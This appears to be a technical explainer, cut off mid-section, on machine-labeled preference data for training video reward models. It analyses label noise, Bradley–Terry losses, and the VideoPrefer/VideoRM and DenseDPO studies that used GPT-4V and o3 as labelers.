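# Machine-Labeled Preference Data for Training Video Reward Models

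## Why video preference labels are made by machine, and what a reward model learns from them

Machine-labeled preference data are pairs of generated video clips in which software, rather than a person, has picked the better clip. Developers use them to train video reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a clip and returns a number, which should be higher the more a person would like the clip as a response to the prompt.

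Developers need such a number to improve video generators. A text-to-video generator first learns from a large amount of ordinary video. It can then produce something for almost any prompt, but limbs may deform, motion may stutter, or the action in the prompt may never happen. No simple formula measures these faults, so developers train a reward model to stand in for human taste. They then either generate several clips and keep the one with the highest score, or adjust the generator until its clips score higher. The quality of the reward model matters a great deal in the second use because, as *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out, a generator improves only in the properties that its reward model can detect.

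The training data consists of preference pairs. Each pair has two clips made for the same prompt and a label indicating which is better or that they tie. Until recently, people nearly always assigned these labels.

### What human labels cost

The usual point of comparison is the dataset behind VideoReward, a reward model also known as VideoAlign. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, collected prompts from the internet, expanded them with the language model GPT-4o and refined them into a set of 16,000. They ran these through 12 video generators to get 108,000 clips, which they paired into 182,000 triplets, each a prompt with two clips from different generators. Professional annotators judged which clip in each triplet looked better, which moved better and which fit the text better, with ties allowed on each question. They also gave every clip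 scores from 1 to 5. Three people trained on written guidelines judged each sample, and another reviewer settled disagreements.

Having three people each answer three questions about every pair requires about 1.6 million judgments. If each clip lasts five seconds, the annotators would need about 1,500 hours in total to watch every pair once, not counting time to rewatch clips or decide on answers.

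Later projects have also needed a lot of human labor. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) used 40 trained annotators to get 84,597 pairs, and asked them only about motion. *MJ-VIDEO* (2025) has a finer rubric of 28 criteria and needs 72 annotations per pair, or 390,312 for its 5,421 pairs. Quality control adds to the work. For its 64,390 pairs, *Reward Lightning* (2026) mixed in 5% trap pairs and threw out the work of any annotator who failed them. The voting page in *WorldJen* (2026) locks its buttons for ten seconds to stop people from voting without watching.

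Much of this labor produces no training data. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) had people compare 30,000 pairs and kept about 10,000 after removing ties. Labels also become outdated as generators improve. Liu and colleagues built their dataset because the existing ones held short, low-resolution clips from early generators, full of glitches that newer generators no longer produce. The newest generator in their own dataset dates from September 2024 and is now old too.

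Human annotators also often disagree. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave five annotators the same material in two forms. Their raw agreement was 54.67% when they compared two clips and 77.33% when they judged whether a single clip passed a stated criterion. Some of that difference could come from different rates of chance agreement, but Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance, was also lower for comparisons (0.35 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). Lian and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to pairs of similar quality, where annotators have to choose arbitrarily.

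### Where machine labels come from

The most direct substitute for a human annotator is a judge, a general vision-language model that takes in images and text, answers in text, and is prompted to score or compare clips. *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* cites the cost of manual annotation as its reason for using such models, and reports collecting 135,000 preference annotations from them, covering two dimensions of quality. The judge is the teacher, and the reward model trained on its labels is the student. A judge can label any pair of clips on any criterion that fits in a prompt, but it often sees only a handful of still frames, so its labels may not reflect what happens between them.

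Automatic metrics are narrower, each scoring one property of a clip, such as sharpness, smoothness of motion or match to the text. *VideoDPO* (2024) combines its measurements into a single score called OmniScore. It generates several clips for each prompt, scores them all, and pairs the highest-scoring clip with the lowest, on the reasoning that the widest gap gives the clearest training signal. Such labels are cheap and repeatable, but their quality depends on how the score is computed. For example, a smoothness metric can give a high score to a clip in which almost nothing moves.

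Labels made by construction don't require anyone to judge each pair. Someone damages a copy of a clip, and the original is labeled as the better of the two. Li and colleagues cut a clip into six segments and shuffle them, which keeps every frame but puts events in the wrong order. They made 160,000 training pairs with this and seven other kinds of change, and asked people only to confirm, once per kind, that viewers can see the difference. *SLVMEval* (Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to films up to three hours long, lowering contrast or deleting scenes, but uses the pairs to test judges rather than to train a reward model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) applies it to still images. These labels are highly reliable when the damage is obvious, but the reward model is trained only on faults that someone thought to create.

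### From labels to scores

Whatever the source of the labels, the step from "A is better than B" to a score for each clip usually runs through the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each clip a score r and sets the probability that A beats B to

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps the difference between two scores to a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large positive difference gives nearly 1. Adding 10 to every score does not change the result, because the differences stay the same. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

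Training minimizes the loss −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser), averaged over all pairs, where r is the model's score for a clip. Suppose the model scores clip A 0.8 above clip B, which gives A a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69 of being preferred. If the label correctly favors A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the label has been flipped to B, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and training narrows the gap. The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome the label rules out, which is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the flipped one, so here the wrong label pushes the scores more than twice as hard.

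A reward model can instead be trained to reproduce the 1-to-5 scores directly, without pairs. Liu and colleagues had both kinds of label from the same annotators and tried both methods. The Bradley–Terry model was more accurate at every training set size. On *VideoGen-RewardBench*, their separate test set of 26,500 human-labeled pairs, it picked the preferred clip 72.58% of the time, modestly better than the 70.16% for score regression, counting only pairs with a clear overall winner. They attribute the advantage to annotators' ability to tell apart two clips that they would give the same score.

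The plain formula has no place for ties. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained without them often put a sizeable gap between clips that people had called equal. Their remedy is an extension with a parameter θ, greater than 1, that sets how readily the model expects a tie:

P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + θ·e^(r_B)),

with the mirror image for B and the remaining probability for a tie. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two scores in the denominator for A. Taken literally, it would never let A's chance of winning exceed 1/θ.) With their setting of θ = 5, two clips with equal scores tie with probability 0.67. A gap of 0.8 still leaves a tie as the likeliest outcome, at 0.61, with 0.31 for A and 0.08 for B. The benefit shows up mainly where ties count. On visual quality, accuracy over three outcomes (A, B or tie, with the tie threshold set at its most favorable value) rose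 from 52.33% to 60.52%, while accuracy on clear winners hardly moved.

Lian and colleagues treat two clips as tied only when both pass a criterion, and their loss then trains the model to score them similarly. They don't treat two failures as a tie, because one failed clip can easily be worse than another.

### Random and systematic error

Every source of labels makes mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. This is because a reward model learns the proportions in its labels, whatever produced them. If the labels on some type of pair disagree and a share q of them favors A, the average loss is smallest when the model's probability for A equals q.

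Suppose a careful labeler would prefer clip A to clip B with probability p, and each label is flipped at random with probability e. The reward model then learns the probability p(1−e) + (1−p)e, which is the share of labels that favor A. Work on noise-tolerant training, such as *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), commonly starts from a flip rate of this kind. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.3, the learned probability is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, and the gap between the clips' reward scores falls from 2.20 to 0.66. A still scores higher, and will as long as e is below one half, because the flips multiply the probability's distance from 0.5 by (1 − 2e).

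Experiments on text reward models fit this picture fairly well. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and saw little loss of accuracy until 30 to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% of labels flipped, most of their models kept over 90% of their best accuracy, but one kept only 78.9%. The predicted probabilities drifted toward 0.5 and did not reverse.

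Wrong labels also do damage that accuracy doesn't show. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that the average score margin had already halved when 16% of labels were wrong for a small text model and 33% for a larger one, while the share of pairs ranked correctly barely changed. The margins matter because developers who train a generator against a reward model use its scores as well as its rankings. More data can make up for some of the loss. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the expected improvement with model size persisted even though noise had changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though it probably took more comparisons. There is less evidence for video, but Wu and colleagues also got worse generators when they flipped 20% or 40% of their labels.

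Real labeling mistakes are not spread evenly across pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who err more often the closer two answers are in quality, which is surely more realistic than a fixed flip rate. These errors are still random, since each close pair is more likely to get the right label than the wrong one. In its text experiments, *Aligning to Illusions* instead reversed every label in a chosen group of pairs. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Because every label in the reversed group was wrong, the model had no correct majority to learn from there.

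A labeler that consistently favors one kind of clip makes systematic errors, which can reverse a preference. Suppose clip A shows a lively dance and deserves a score 0.8 above clip B, in which the dancer hardly moves. If the labeler's bias toward still clips adds 1.5 points to B, the apparent gap is −0.7, the labels favor A only 33% of the time, and the reward model learns that B is better. Ten times as many labels from the same source would only reinforce the error. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use the Bradley–Terry formula to argue that errors average out when they are independent and centered on the true preference, while a persistent shift in one direction survives averaging and may enter the learned reward. They offer this as a hypothesis to test in human raters under stress, but the reasoning does not depend on who does the labeling.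 It seems to apply with more force to machines, because three human annotators can outvote a fourth with unusual taste, while one model run three times with the same prompt will mostly repeat its own bias.

Human annotators also make systematic errors. Wu and colleagues noticed that they favor still clips, as in the example. Current generators produce more flaws in lively clips than in slow ones, and people tend to choose the cleaner clip. Machine labels may inherit this low-motion bias or add others.

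An agreement figure (the share of pairs on which a labeler picks the same clip as the human reference) doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Two judges could each match people on 80 pairs out of 100. If the first judge's 20 errors are scattered at random, a reward model trained on enough of its labels will mostly get the order right. But if the second is wrong on exactly the 20 pairs where the better clip has the most motion, a reward model trained on its labels will learn to penalize motion. Both judges could even reach the human ceiling, the rate at which people agree with one another.

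### Using the pairs without a reward model

Preference pairs can also train a generator directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) computes each clip's score from the generator itself. Video generators usually work by removing noise, so the training procedure adds noise to both clips in a pair and measures the generator's error in predicting what to remove. It compares that error with the error of a frozen copy of the generator from before training. A clip scores higher the further the generator's error falls below the copy's. These scores go into the same σ formula as before, and the loss falls as the generator improves on the preferred clip relative to the rejected one.

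The method needs only the clips and the labels, so the labels can come from any of the three sources. For their DPO experiments, Liu and colleagues relabeled the training pairs with VideoReward, so the generator learned from a machine's imitation of the human labels. The calculations about wrong labels also apply here. Wu and colleagues trained a generator by ordinary DPO on human-labeled pairs that favored still clips, and its videos moved less than before.

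## GPT-4V as annotator: the VideoPrefer dataset and the VideoRM reward model

*Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (2024) was the first large test of machine labels for video. A team from Microsoft Research Asia and two universities used GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, to label the VideoPrefer dataset, then trained a reward model, VideoRM, on the labels. Later projects have reached higher accuracy with stronger judges and newer clips, but the work is still useful because the team also trained the same model on human labels and could compare the two sources.

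### Building the dataset

The team sampled about 12,900 prompts from VidProM, a collection of 1.67 million prompts for video generators. They added about 900 captions from ActivityNet and MSR-VTT, two datasets of real footage with written descriptions. For each of these roughly 14,000 prompts, they gathered four clips, usually from generators drawn at random from a pool of eight. When the prompt was a caption, one of the four was the real clip it described.

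The resulting 54,000 clips look primitive now. ModelScope, the largest source, supplied 21% of them at 256 × 256 pixels, and the generated clips with a listed length last 1.6 to 3 seconds.

GPT-4V scored each clip separately, from sampled frames, on two scales from 1 to 5. One scale was for prompt-following, from "irrelevant" to full compliance, and the other was for quality. The team then derived preferences by comparing the clips' scores.

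Four clips form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, and a pair with equal scores yields no preference. The team published the scores for one prompt, in which a man types on a portable computer while a cat watches him:

| Clip | Prompt-following | Quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 |

On prompt-following, A ties with D and B ties with C, which leaves four preferences. On quality, only A and D tie, which leaves five. Counting the two scales separately would also explain the size of the dataset. The 14,000 prompts give at most 84,000 pairs, too few for the reported 135,000 preference choices. With two scales there are 168,000 possible choices, and about a fifth would have been ties.

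VideoRM learned from fewer than 135,000 choices because the team first averaged each clip's two scores. In the example, averaging leaves only three pairs, and C loses all of them. A and B tie, even though A followed the prompt better and B looked better. The averaged dataset therefore has at most 84,000 pairs, and probably considerably fewer.

Scores on a short scale are also noisy. Lian and colleagues argue that multi-level ratings vary most at the boundaries between levels. A clip that falls between 3 and 4 has to be scored as one or the other, and in VideoPrefer that choice can turn a tie into a win.

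The quality score combined sharpness, lighting, color, composition, consistency over time and motion in one number. The written level descriptions don't mention motion until level 4. In the example, clip A got a 3 even though the man and the cat hardly move. Clip C, in which the man taps at the keyboard, got a 2 because the laptop deforms and objects disappear. Many people would agree with both scores, but pairs like this one introduce a bias toward low motion into a reward model. The instructions also put the rating before the rationale, so GPT-4V had already chosen a number when it wrote its explanation.

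GPT-4V accepted at most ten frames, so the team tried four, six, eight and ten, and the labels were most accurate with eight. They think ten frames made the input too long for GPT-4V to handle well. Eight frames is half of a ModelScope clip, which has only 16, but would be one frame in fifteen of a five-second clip at 24 frames per second. The team also tried temperatures (a setting for the randomness of the output) from 0.3 to 0.9, and lower temperatures gave more accurate labels.

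### Checking GPT-4V against human raters

The Microsoft team checked GPT-4V's labels against human ratings from TVGE, a dataset of 2,543 clips from five generators introduced in *Towards A Better Metric for Text-to-Video Generation* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024). Ten trained people rated every clip from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the text, and separately on quality. The team had several models label a subset of TVGE and measured how often they agreed with the human ratings on text alignment. GPT-4V agreed on 69.65% of pairs, Gemini Pro Vision on 64.71%, and the best open model, mPLUG-OWL2-V, on 61.87%. Three other open models agreed on 53 to 54%, barely above chance. The team does not give the size of the subset or say how it handled ties.

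The VideoPrefer paper calls GPT-4V a reliable annotator because its 69.65% on TVGE is very close to the rate at which qualified human annotators agree, approximately 70%. The paper cites four earlier works for the 70% figure, but none of them measured it on video. Three are about text, and the fourth is the same team's study of still images, *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). Human agreement depends heavily on the pairs being compared, so this figure cannot serve as the human ceiling for TVGE.

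The correlations that the team reports beside the accuracies describe a different procedure from the one that produced VideoPrefer. For GPT-4V they are 0.486 (Spearman) and 0.360 (Kendall), where 1 would mean the same ranking as the human raters. Wu, Fang and colleagues had already published exactly these numbers, and the two papers also match on all four other models they share. In the earlier work, the language model GPT-3.5 turned each prompt into multiple-choice questions, such as how many dogs are in the video. GPT-4V answered them from the frames, with the help of motion paths from tracking software. A clip's score was the share of correct answers, whereas for VideoPrefer GPT-4V rated clips from 1 to 5.

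It's less clear where the accuracies come from. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties, 0.360 corresponds to an accuracy of 68%, close to the reported 69.65%. For the open model InstructBLIP, the same conversion gives 62%, but the team reports 54.33%. The team probably computed the accuracies on different pairs or treated ties differently, and may or may not have used the 1-to-5 instructions.

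The larger gap in the validation is that it covers only text alignment. TVGE also has human quality ratings, but the VideoPrefer team reports no check against them. Agreement on alignment is weak evidence of agreement on quality, because the human ratings for the two have a Spearman correlation of only 0.223. The quality ratings would have been an imperfect check anyway. Wu, Fang and colleagues told their raters to look only for technical faults such as blur, flicker and unnatural motion, while GPT-4V was also told to reward good composition and "emotional impact".

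The limited evidence on how well GPT-4V understands events over time is not encouraging. On 500 TVGE clips, Wu, Fang and colleagues found that it correctly answered 63% of questions about space and 51% of questions about time, where random guessing would get about 25%. When its input left out motion paths, its score on time fell to 44%. VideoPrefer's instructions gave GPT-4V only frames, without motion paths, but half of the dataset's scores depended partly on temporal consistency and motion.

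*MantisScore* (2024) reports that prompting GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to assess videos gave a low correlation with human ratings, whereas the Microsoft team describes a high degree of concordance. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a correlation of 0.486 is moderate and could support either description.

### What VideoRM took from human labels

VideoRM is built on HPS v2, a reward model for still images. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) made HPS v2 in *Human Preference Score v2* by training CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, on human preferences. Annotators ranked four images for each of 107,515 training prompts. Each ranking gives six pairs, for a total of 645,090 human choices. VideoPrefer also gets six pairs from each ranking, but GPT-4V did the ranking.

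The Microsoft team added two parts to HPS v2 so that it could handle video. The first has no trainable parameters and passes some of each frame's features to the neighboring frames. The second, a temporal transformer, combines the features of eight frames, in order, into a single representation of the clip. VideoRM scores the clip by how well this representation matches the prompt, and it is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

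The team froze the text encoder and image layers and trained only the temporal transformer. Nearly everything VideoRM can detect in a single frame therefore comes from human choices about images. It learned from GPT-4V's labels how to combine frames.

The team reports that a version of VideoRM trained without any of the existing human-labeled video datasets beats every image reward model. This result is useful to anyone who has no human video labels, but it doesn't show that machine labels can replace human ones altogether, because the model had already learned from more than half a million human choices. The dataset those choices come from is also dated. According to *HPSv3* (2025), its newest image generator is Stable Diffusion 2.0, and its real photographs are of low quality.

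The team also tried starting VideoRM from PickScore and ImageReward instead of HPS v2. After training on both human and GPT-4V video labels, VideoRM averaged 67.5% accuracy when it started from HPS v2, 67.7% from PickScore and 66.7% from ImageReward. All three starting models had already learned from human preferences about images. The team reports no run that started from plain CLIP, which would have shown how accurate VideoRM could become with GPT-4V's labels alone.

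### GPT-4V labels against human labels

The team trained VideoRM-V on GPT-4V's labels, VideoRM-H on three human-labeled video datasets, and the final VideoRM on both. They tested each version on held-out pairs from the same three human datasets, which were TVGE, T2VQA-DB, and the human preferences collected for VBench, a suite of automatic metrics. T2VQA-DB comes from *Subjective-Aligned Dataset and Metric for Text-to-Video Quality Assessment* (2024) and has 10,000 clips by nine generators. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model picked the clip that people preferred. The image models scored each frame separately and took the average.

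| Reward model | Video labels in training | TVGE | VBench | T2VQA-DB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | none | 69.5 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 59.3 |
| PickScore | none | 64.7 | 53.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| VideoRM-H | human | 72.8 | 60.2 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| VideoRM-V | GPT-4V | 73.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 66.4 |
| VideoRM | both | 73.7 | 63.5 | 65.4 | 67.5 |

Both kinds of video label clearly helped. GPT-4V's labels raised the average 7.1 points above HPS v2 and 6.5 above PickScore, the best image model. The gain over HPS v2 varied by benchmark. On TVGE, HPS v2 already scored 69.5% without any video labels, and GPT-4V's labels added only 3.5 points. On T2VQA-DB they added 12.3, but HPS v2 had been close to chance there, and PickScore had done much better, also without training on video.

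GPT-4V's labels and human labels seem to have done about equally well, since GPT-4V's 0.6-point lead is too small to mean much. Even if all of the roughly 27,000 test pairs were independent, sampling error alone would give each average a standard error of about 0.4 points. Training the same model with a different random seed would add more variation, but the team did not repeat its runs because of the computing time. Architecture mattered more than the source of the labels, since replacing the temporal transformer with a simple convolution lowered the score by 4.2 points.

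Even that is a good result for GPT-4V, because the test favored the human labels. VideoRM-H, unlike VideoRM-V, was trained on the same datasets that supplied the test pairs. The team chose the test pairs at random, so VideoRM-H may have seen some of the same clips in other pairs during training.

But the two models' training sets differ in more than their labels. VideoPrefer has 14,000 prompts, while the three human datasets have about 2,500 between them, and the clips come from different generators. "Better" also means something different in each human dataset. The team averaged TVGE's ratings for alignment and quality, T2VQA-DB has one overall score, and the VBench pairs mix 16 separate criteria, from color to smoothness of motion. A single reward score can't capture all 16, which probably explains the low accuracy of every model on VBench. VideoRM-V may have matched VideoRM-H because its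 training data was broader and more consistent, and a model trained on human labels of VideoPrefer's own clips might have done better than either. Isolating the effect of the labeler would require having people and GPT-4V label the same pairs and training one model on each set of labels.

The real clips are another possible weakness. Natural footage differs so much from ModelScope's output that a reward model could learn to recognize it and always rank it first, which would teach the model little about choosing between two generated clips. But VideoPrefer has only about 930 real clips, or about 1.7% of the total. Each appears in three of the six pairs for its prompt, so together they affect about 3% of all possible pairs. That is too few to distort the results much, or to support the team's claim that real footage makes the dataset more general. Differences among the eight generators affect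 far more pairs, and could let a model rank clips by recognizing their source.

### Human studies of the clips

The team also asked people to judge the clips that VideoRM selected. It used ModelScope to generate 32 clips for each of 200 prompts, and each reward model chose its top three. Five annotators then compared the selections, with ties allowed. VideoRM's choices won 72% of the time against CLIP's, 67% against ImageReward's, 65% against HPS v2's and 62% against PickScore's. The team doesn't explain how it counted ties in these percentages.

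Training a generator with the reward model is a harder test, because the generator can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The team fine-tuned ModelScope on 2,000 prompts and clips for 400 training steps. In each step, the generator produced a clip by gradually removing noise, VideoRM scored the clip, and the team adjusted the generator to raise the score. To save computing time, they calculated the adjustments from only the last ten denoising steps.

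The VideoRM team ran the same procedure with HPS v2 as the reward model, which is the fairest comparison. They also ran an older method, InstructVideo, with each reward model. Five annotators compared the results on 100 prompts. The team reports that people preferred clips from the generators trained with VideoRM under both methods, but it published the win rates only as a chart, without numbers in the text. Scores from several other reward models also rose during training. This is weaker evidence than the human votes, because VideoRM shares its image layers with one of those models, HPS v2, and a generator can raise all of their scores by exploiting a shared weakness.

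Neither study tests GPT-4V's labels alone. Both apparently used the final VideoRM, which was also trained on human video labels, so part of the result is due to those labels. The team drew the 2,000 fine-tuning examples partly from the three human datasets that supplied the 100 test prompts, and doesn't mention keeping the training examples and test prompts separate. It also did not measure how much the clips moved before and after training, so the generator may have learned to raise its VideoRM scores by making calmer clips.

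### What has changed since 2024

VideoPrefer was the largest open dataset of its kind when it appeared, but Liu and colleagues surpassed it in January 2025 with 182,000 human-labeled triplets. Test sets have also changed. *VR-Thinker* (2025), a later video reward model, was tested on VideoGen-RewardBench, GenAI-Bench and MJ-Bench-Video, so VideoRM's 67.5% accuracy cannot be compared with that of recent models.

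GPT-4V, the labeler, is no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists December 6, 2024 as the shutdown date for the preview version of GPT-4 with vision, and October 23, 2026 for its successor, GPT-4 Turbo. The Microsoft team does not specify which version it used. Researchers can still train on VideoPrefer's labels, but they can no longer use the same GPT-4V to label new clips or to score the old ones again and check how consistent its labels are.

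## GPT-o3 labeling one-second segments: DenseDPO

The VideoPrefer team asked GPT-4V to rate whole clips one at a time. For DenseDPO, Wu and colleagues at Snap Research and the University of Toronto instead generated pairs of clips that move in the same way, cut them into one-second segments, and asked a judge which segment was better. They used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that they call GPT-o3, as the judge.

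DenseDPO used the GPT-o3 labels to train a video generator directly by DPO, without training a reward model. The work is still relevant to reward models because the team checked the labels against thousands of human ones and tried to remove the low-motion bias that affects both human and machine labelers.

### Why annotators choose the stiller clip

Developers usually make a preference pair by running a generator twice on the same prompt, starting from unrelated random noise. The two clips can then differ in layout, camera angle and action, and one often moves much more than the other. This difference in motion leads to the low-motion bias, because the calmer clip is usually cleaner and annotators tend to pick it.

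The instructions probably made this worse. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to consider text alignment, visual quality and consistency over time. The list doesn't include the amount of motion, and a nearly still clip has an advantage on the last two criteria.

The team trained its generator by ordinary DPO on about 10,000 of these human-labeled pairs, then tested it on two sets of prompts that call for difficult motion. Dynamic degree, which in VBench is roughly the percentage of clips that aren't static, fell from 83.69 to 72.55 on MotionBench (419 prompts) and from 84.16 to 80.25 on VideoJAM-bench (128 prompts). All the other VBench scores rose. Part of that rise may come from the lost motion, because still clips tend to score higher on smoothness and consistency.

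Other teams have had the same problem. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang et al., 2024) trained a generator by DPO on pairs labeled by its own reward model, and the generator's dynamics score dropped from 0.053 to 0.034. VideoDPO, which takes its labels from automatic metrics, also lost motion. The problem persists with better generators. In *CoRe* (2026), a generator trained against a reward model with a fixed target score drifted toward static clips, and its dynamic degree fell from 68.1 to 56.9.

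### Making two clips with the same motion

The remedy starts from real footage. Wu and colleagues collected about 55,000 captioned real videos, filtered them for quality and motion, and used GPT-4o to keep only captions that describe challenging movement. To make a pair, they mix one real video x with two different samples of random noise, ε_A and ε_B:

x_A = (1 − η)·x + η·ε_A
x_B = (1 − η)·x + η·ε_B

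The generator then removes the noise from each mixture, guided by the caption. The parameter η sets how much of the real video the noise replaces. At η = 0 the clip would be the original video, and at η = 1 it would be generated in the ordinary way. The team drew η at random between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair. With η = 0.75 and a 40-step sampler, the generator skips the first 10 steps and runs the remaining 30, so each pair takes less computation to make.

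The method works because a generator sets the layout and overall motion in its early steps and fills in detail later. Both clips take their motion from the real video, but their hands, faces and textures differ, and so do their mistakes. Picking the cleaner clip therefore no longer means picking the slower one.

Both clips in a pair need the same η. When the DenseDPO team varied η within pairs, the clip closer to the real video was usually preferred. The training loss fell quickly, but the generator's output didn't improve. The team suspects that the model had learned to recognize statistical traces of the two noise levels. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to do the same.

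The table shows the results for the matched pairs with human labels. The last two columns are VisionReward scores on VideoJAM-bench, and higher is better for every metric.

| Training | Dynamic degree, MotionBench | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Text alignment | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 83.69 | 84.16 | 0.770 | 0.192 |
| Ordinary DPO, unrelated clips | 72.55 | 80.25 | 0.867 | 0.371 |
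| DPO, matched clips, one label per pair | 79.95 | 84.69 | 0.843 | 0.341 |
| DenseDPO, matched clips, one label per second | 84.73 | 85.38 | 0.863 | 0.376 |

Matching the clips recovered all of the lost motion on VideoJAM-bench and about two-thirds of it on MotionBench, but text alignment and visual quality were worse than with ordinary DPO.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the drop in quality. Matched clips are less varied, so the generator has less to learn from. They also cause DPO to make the generator worse at things it already does well. DPO lowers the generator's error on the winning clip and raises it on the losing clip. Where the clips are almost identical, these two pushes should cancel out. But the push from each clip grows with the generator's error on it, and a flaw in one part of a clip seems to increase the error everywhere else. The push from the losing clip is therefore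 stronger, even in the parts that were fine.

They tested this explanation on FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, by blurring a central patch covering 6.25% of each of 5,195 real images. The generator's error was larger on the blurred version even outside the patch, and the gap grew as the blur increased. This confirms that the imbalance exists, but not that it accounts for the whole drop in quality.

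### One label per second

DenseDPO addresses both problems by labeling shorter segments. The two clips in a pair share their motion, so the third second of one shows the same moment as the third second of the other, and an annotator can compare them directly. In more than 60% of pairs, each clip won at least one segment. An annotator giving such a pair a single label would have to call it a tie or favor a clip with visible faults.

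Segment labels also waste less of the annotators' work. When people compared whole clips, they judged about two-thirds of the matched pairs to be ties, about the same share as for unrelated clips. With segment labels, over 80% of pairs had at least one segment with a clear winner. Labeling 10,000 pairs by one-second segment took about as much annotator time as giving 30,000 pairs one label each.

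During training, the generator learns only from segments with a winner. The published formula sums over the segments before applying σ, while the published code applies σ to each frame and then averages, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between them.

DenseDPO also tested other segment lengths, using 5,000 pairs for each. Half-second segments did about as well as one-second segments but cost twice as much to label, and two-second segments did worse on nearly every measure. The later *Mind the Generative Details* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) localizes the loss further by corrupting selected regions of a clip and applying the DPO loss only there, which also protects the intact areas.

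### How GPT-o3 labels a segment

DenseDPO gives GPT-o3 eight frames per second from each clip, so a one-second comparison uses 16 images. In the prompt, it tells GPT-o3 that the clips are similar in layout and motion, and asks only which has fewer artifacts, such as extra fingers, deformed limbs, or objects that melt or vanish. GPT-o3 can answer "first", "second" or "tie", with instructions to choose a tie unless one clip is clearly better.

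The team then asks GPT-o3 again with the clips in the opposite order and keeps the answer only if it picks the same clip both times. Otherwise the segment counts as a tie. This check raised segment accuracy by around 10%, but it doubles the number of queries, so labeling 55,000 five-second pairs would take 550,000 queries.

The prompt avoids favoring still clips only because the clips in each pair match. If a developer used it on two unrelated clips, the resulting judgments would favor the one with less motion.

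Wu and colleagues compared GPT-o3 with four reward models trained on human labels. They measured agreement with human segment labels on 10,000 matched pairs, and with human whole-clip labels on 30,000. Two annotators had labeled each whole-clip pair, and a reviewer had corrected errors. Wu and colleagues excluded every segment or pair that people called a tie from the agreement figures.

| Labeler | Five-second clips | One-second segments |
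|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3, voting over segments | 70.59% | n/a |
| VisionReward | 62.11% | 72.45% |
| VideoReward | 59.65% | 71.89% |
| LiFT | 55.45% | 65.03% |
| GPT-o3 | 53.45% | 70.03% |
| VideoScore | 51.23% | 61.23% |

Every labeler was much more accurate on segments than on whole clips, and GPT-o3 improved the most. Splitting the clips and voting across segments raised its accuracy on whole clips by 17 points, to well above VisionReward's 62.11%. But DenseDPO doesn't report voting results for VisionReward or VideoReward, which were both slightly more accurate than GPT-o3 on segments and might have gained just as much. The result is good evidence for segment voting, but weaker evidence that GPT-o3 is a better labeler than a specialized reward model.

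The 53.45% is also hard to interpret because DenseDPO doesn't explain how it scored GPT-o3's own ties. If a tie counted as a wrong answer, a cautious labeler would score low even if its firm answers were good, and both the prompt and the order check gave GPT-o3 reason to be cautious. Counting ties as wrong would also help explain why a generator trained on GPT-o3's whole-clip labels still improved in visual quality, from 0.192 to 0.284, which is surprising if the labels were almost random.

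### A five-segment vote

Suppose GPT-o3 compares two matched five-second clips, A and B, and gives these answers:

| Second | Choice when A comes first | Choice when B comes first | Segment label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | tie |
| 3 | B | B | B |
| 4 | A | A | A |
| 5 | tie | tie | tie |

In the second row, GPT-o3 picked whichever clip came first, so the order check turns the answer into a tie. The count is two for A, one for B and two ties. A is the preferred clip for the whole pair if ties don't count, but the pair is a tie if a winner needs three of the five segments. The team describes its rule only as majority voting, which could mean either.

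DenseDPO trains directly on the labels for seconds 1, 3 and 4 rather than on the vote, so the generator learns from A in seconds 1 and 4 and from B in second 3. The vote discards the information that B was better there.

Voting didn't make the labels much more accurate than a single segment label (70.59% against 70.03%). A majority of five would be right 84% of the time if GPT-o3 were right on each segment 70% of the time, independently, and the same clip deserved to win all five. But the better clip often changes from one second to the next, and GPT-o3 probably repeats its mistakes within a clip. Wu and colleagues found that it doesn't understand complex motion such as a cartwheel or a tennis stroke, partly because the action doesn't finish within a second.

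### Training on GPT-o3's labels and on human labels

The team trained generators on the different labels and scored their clips with VisionReward on VideoJAM-bench.

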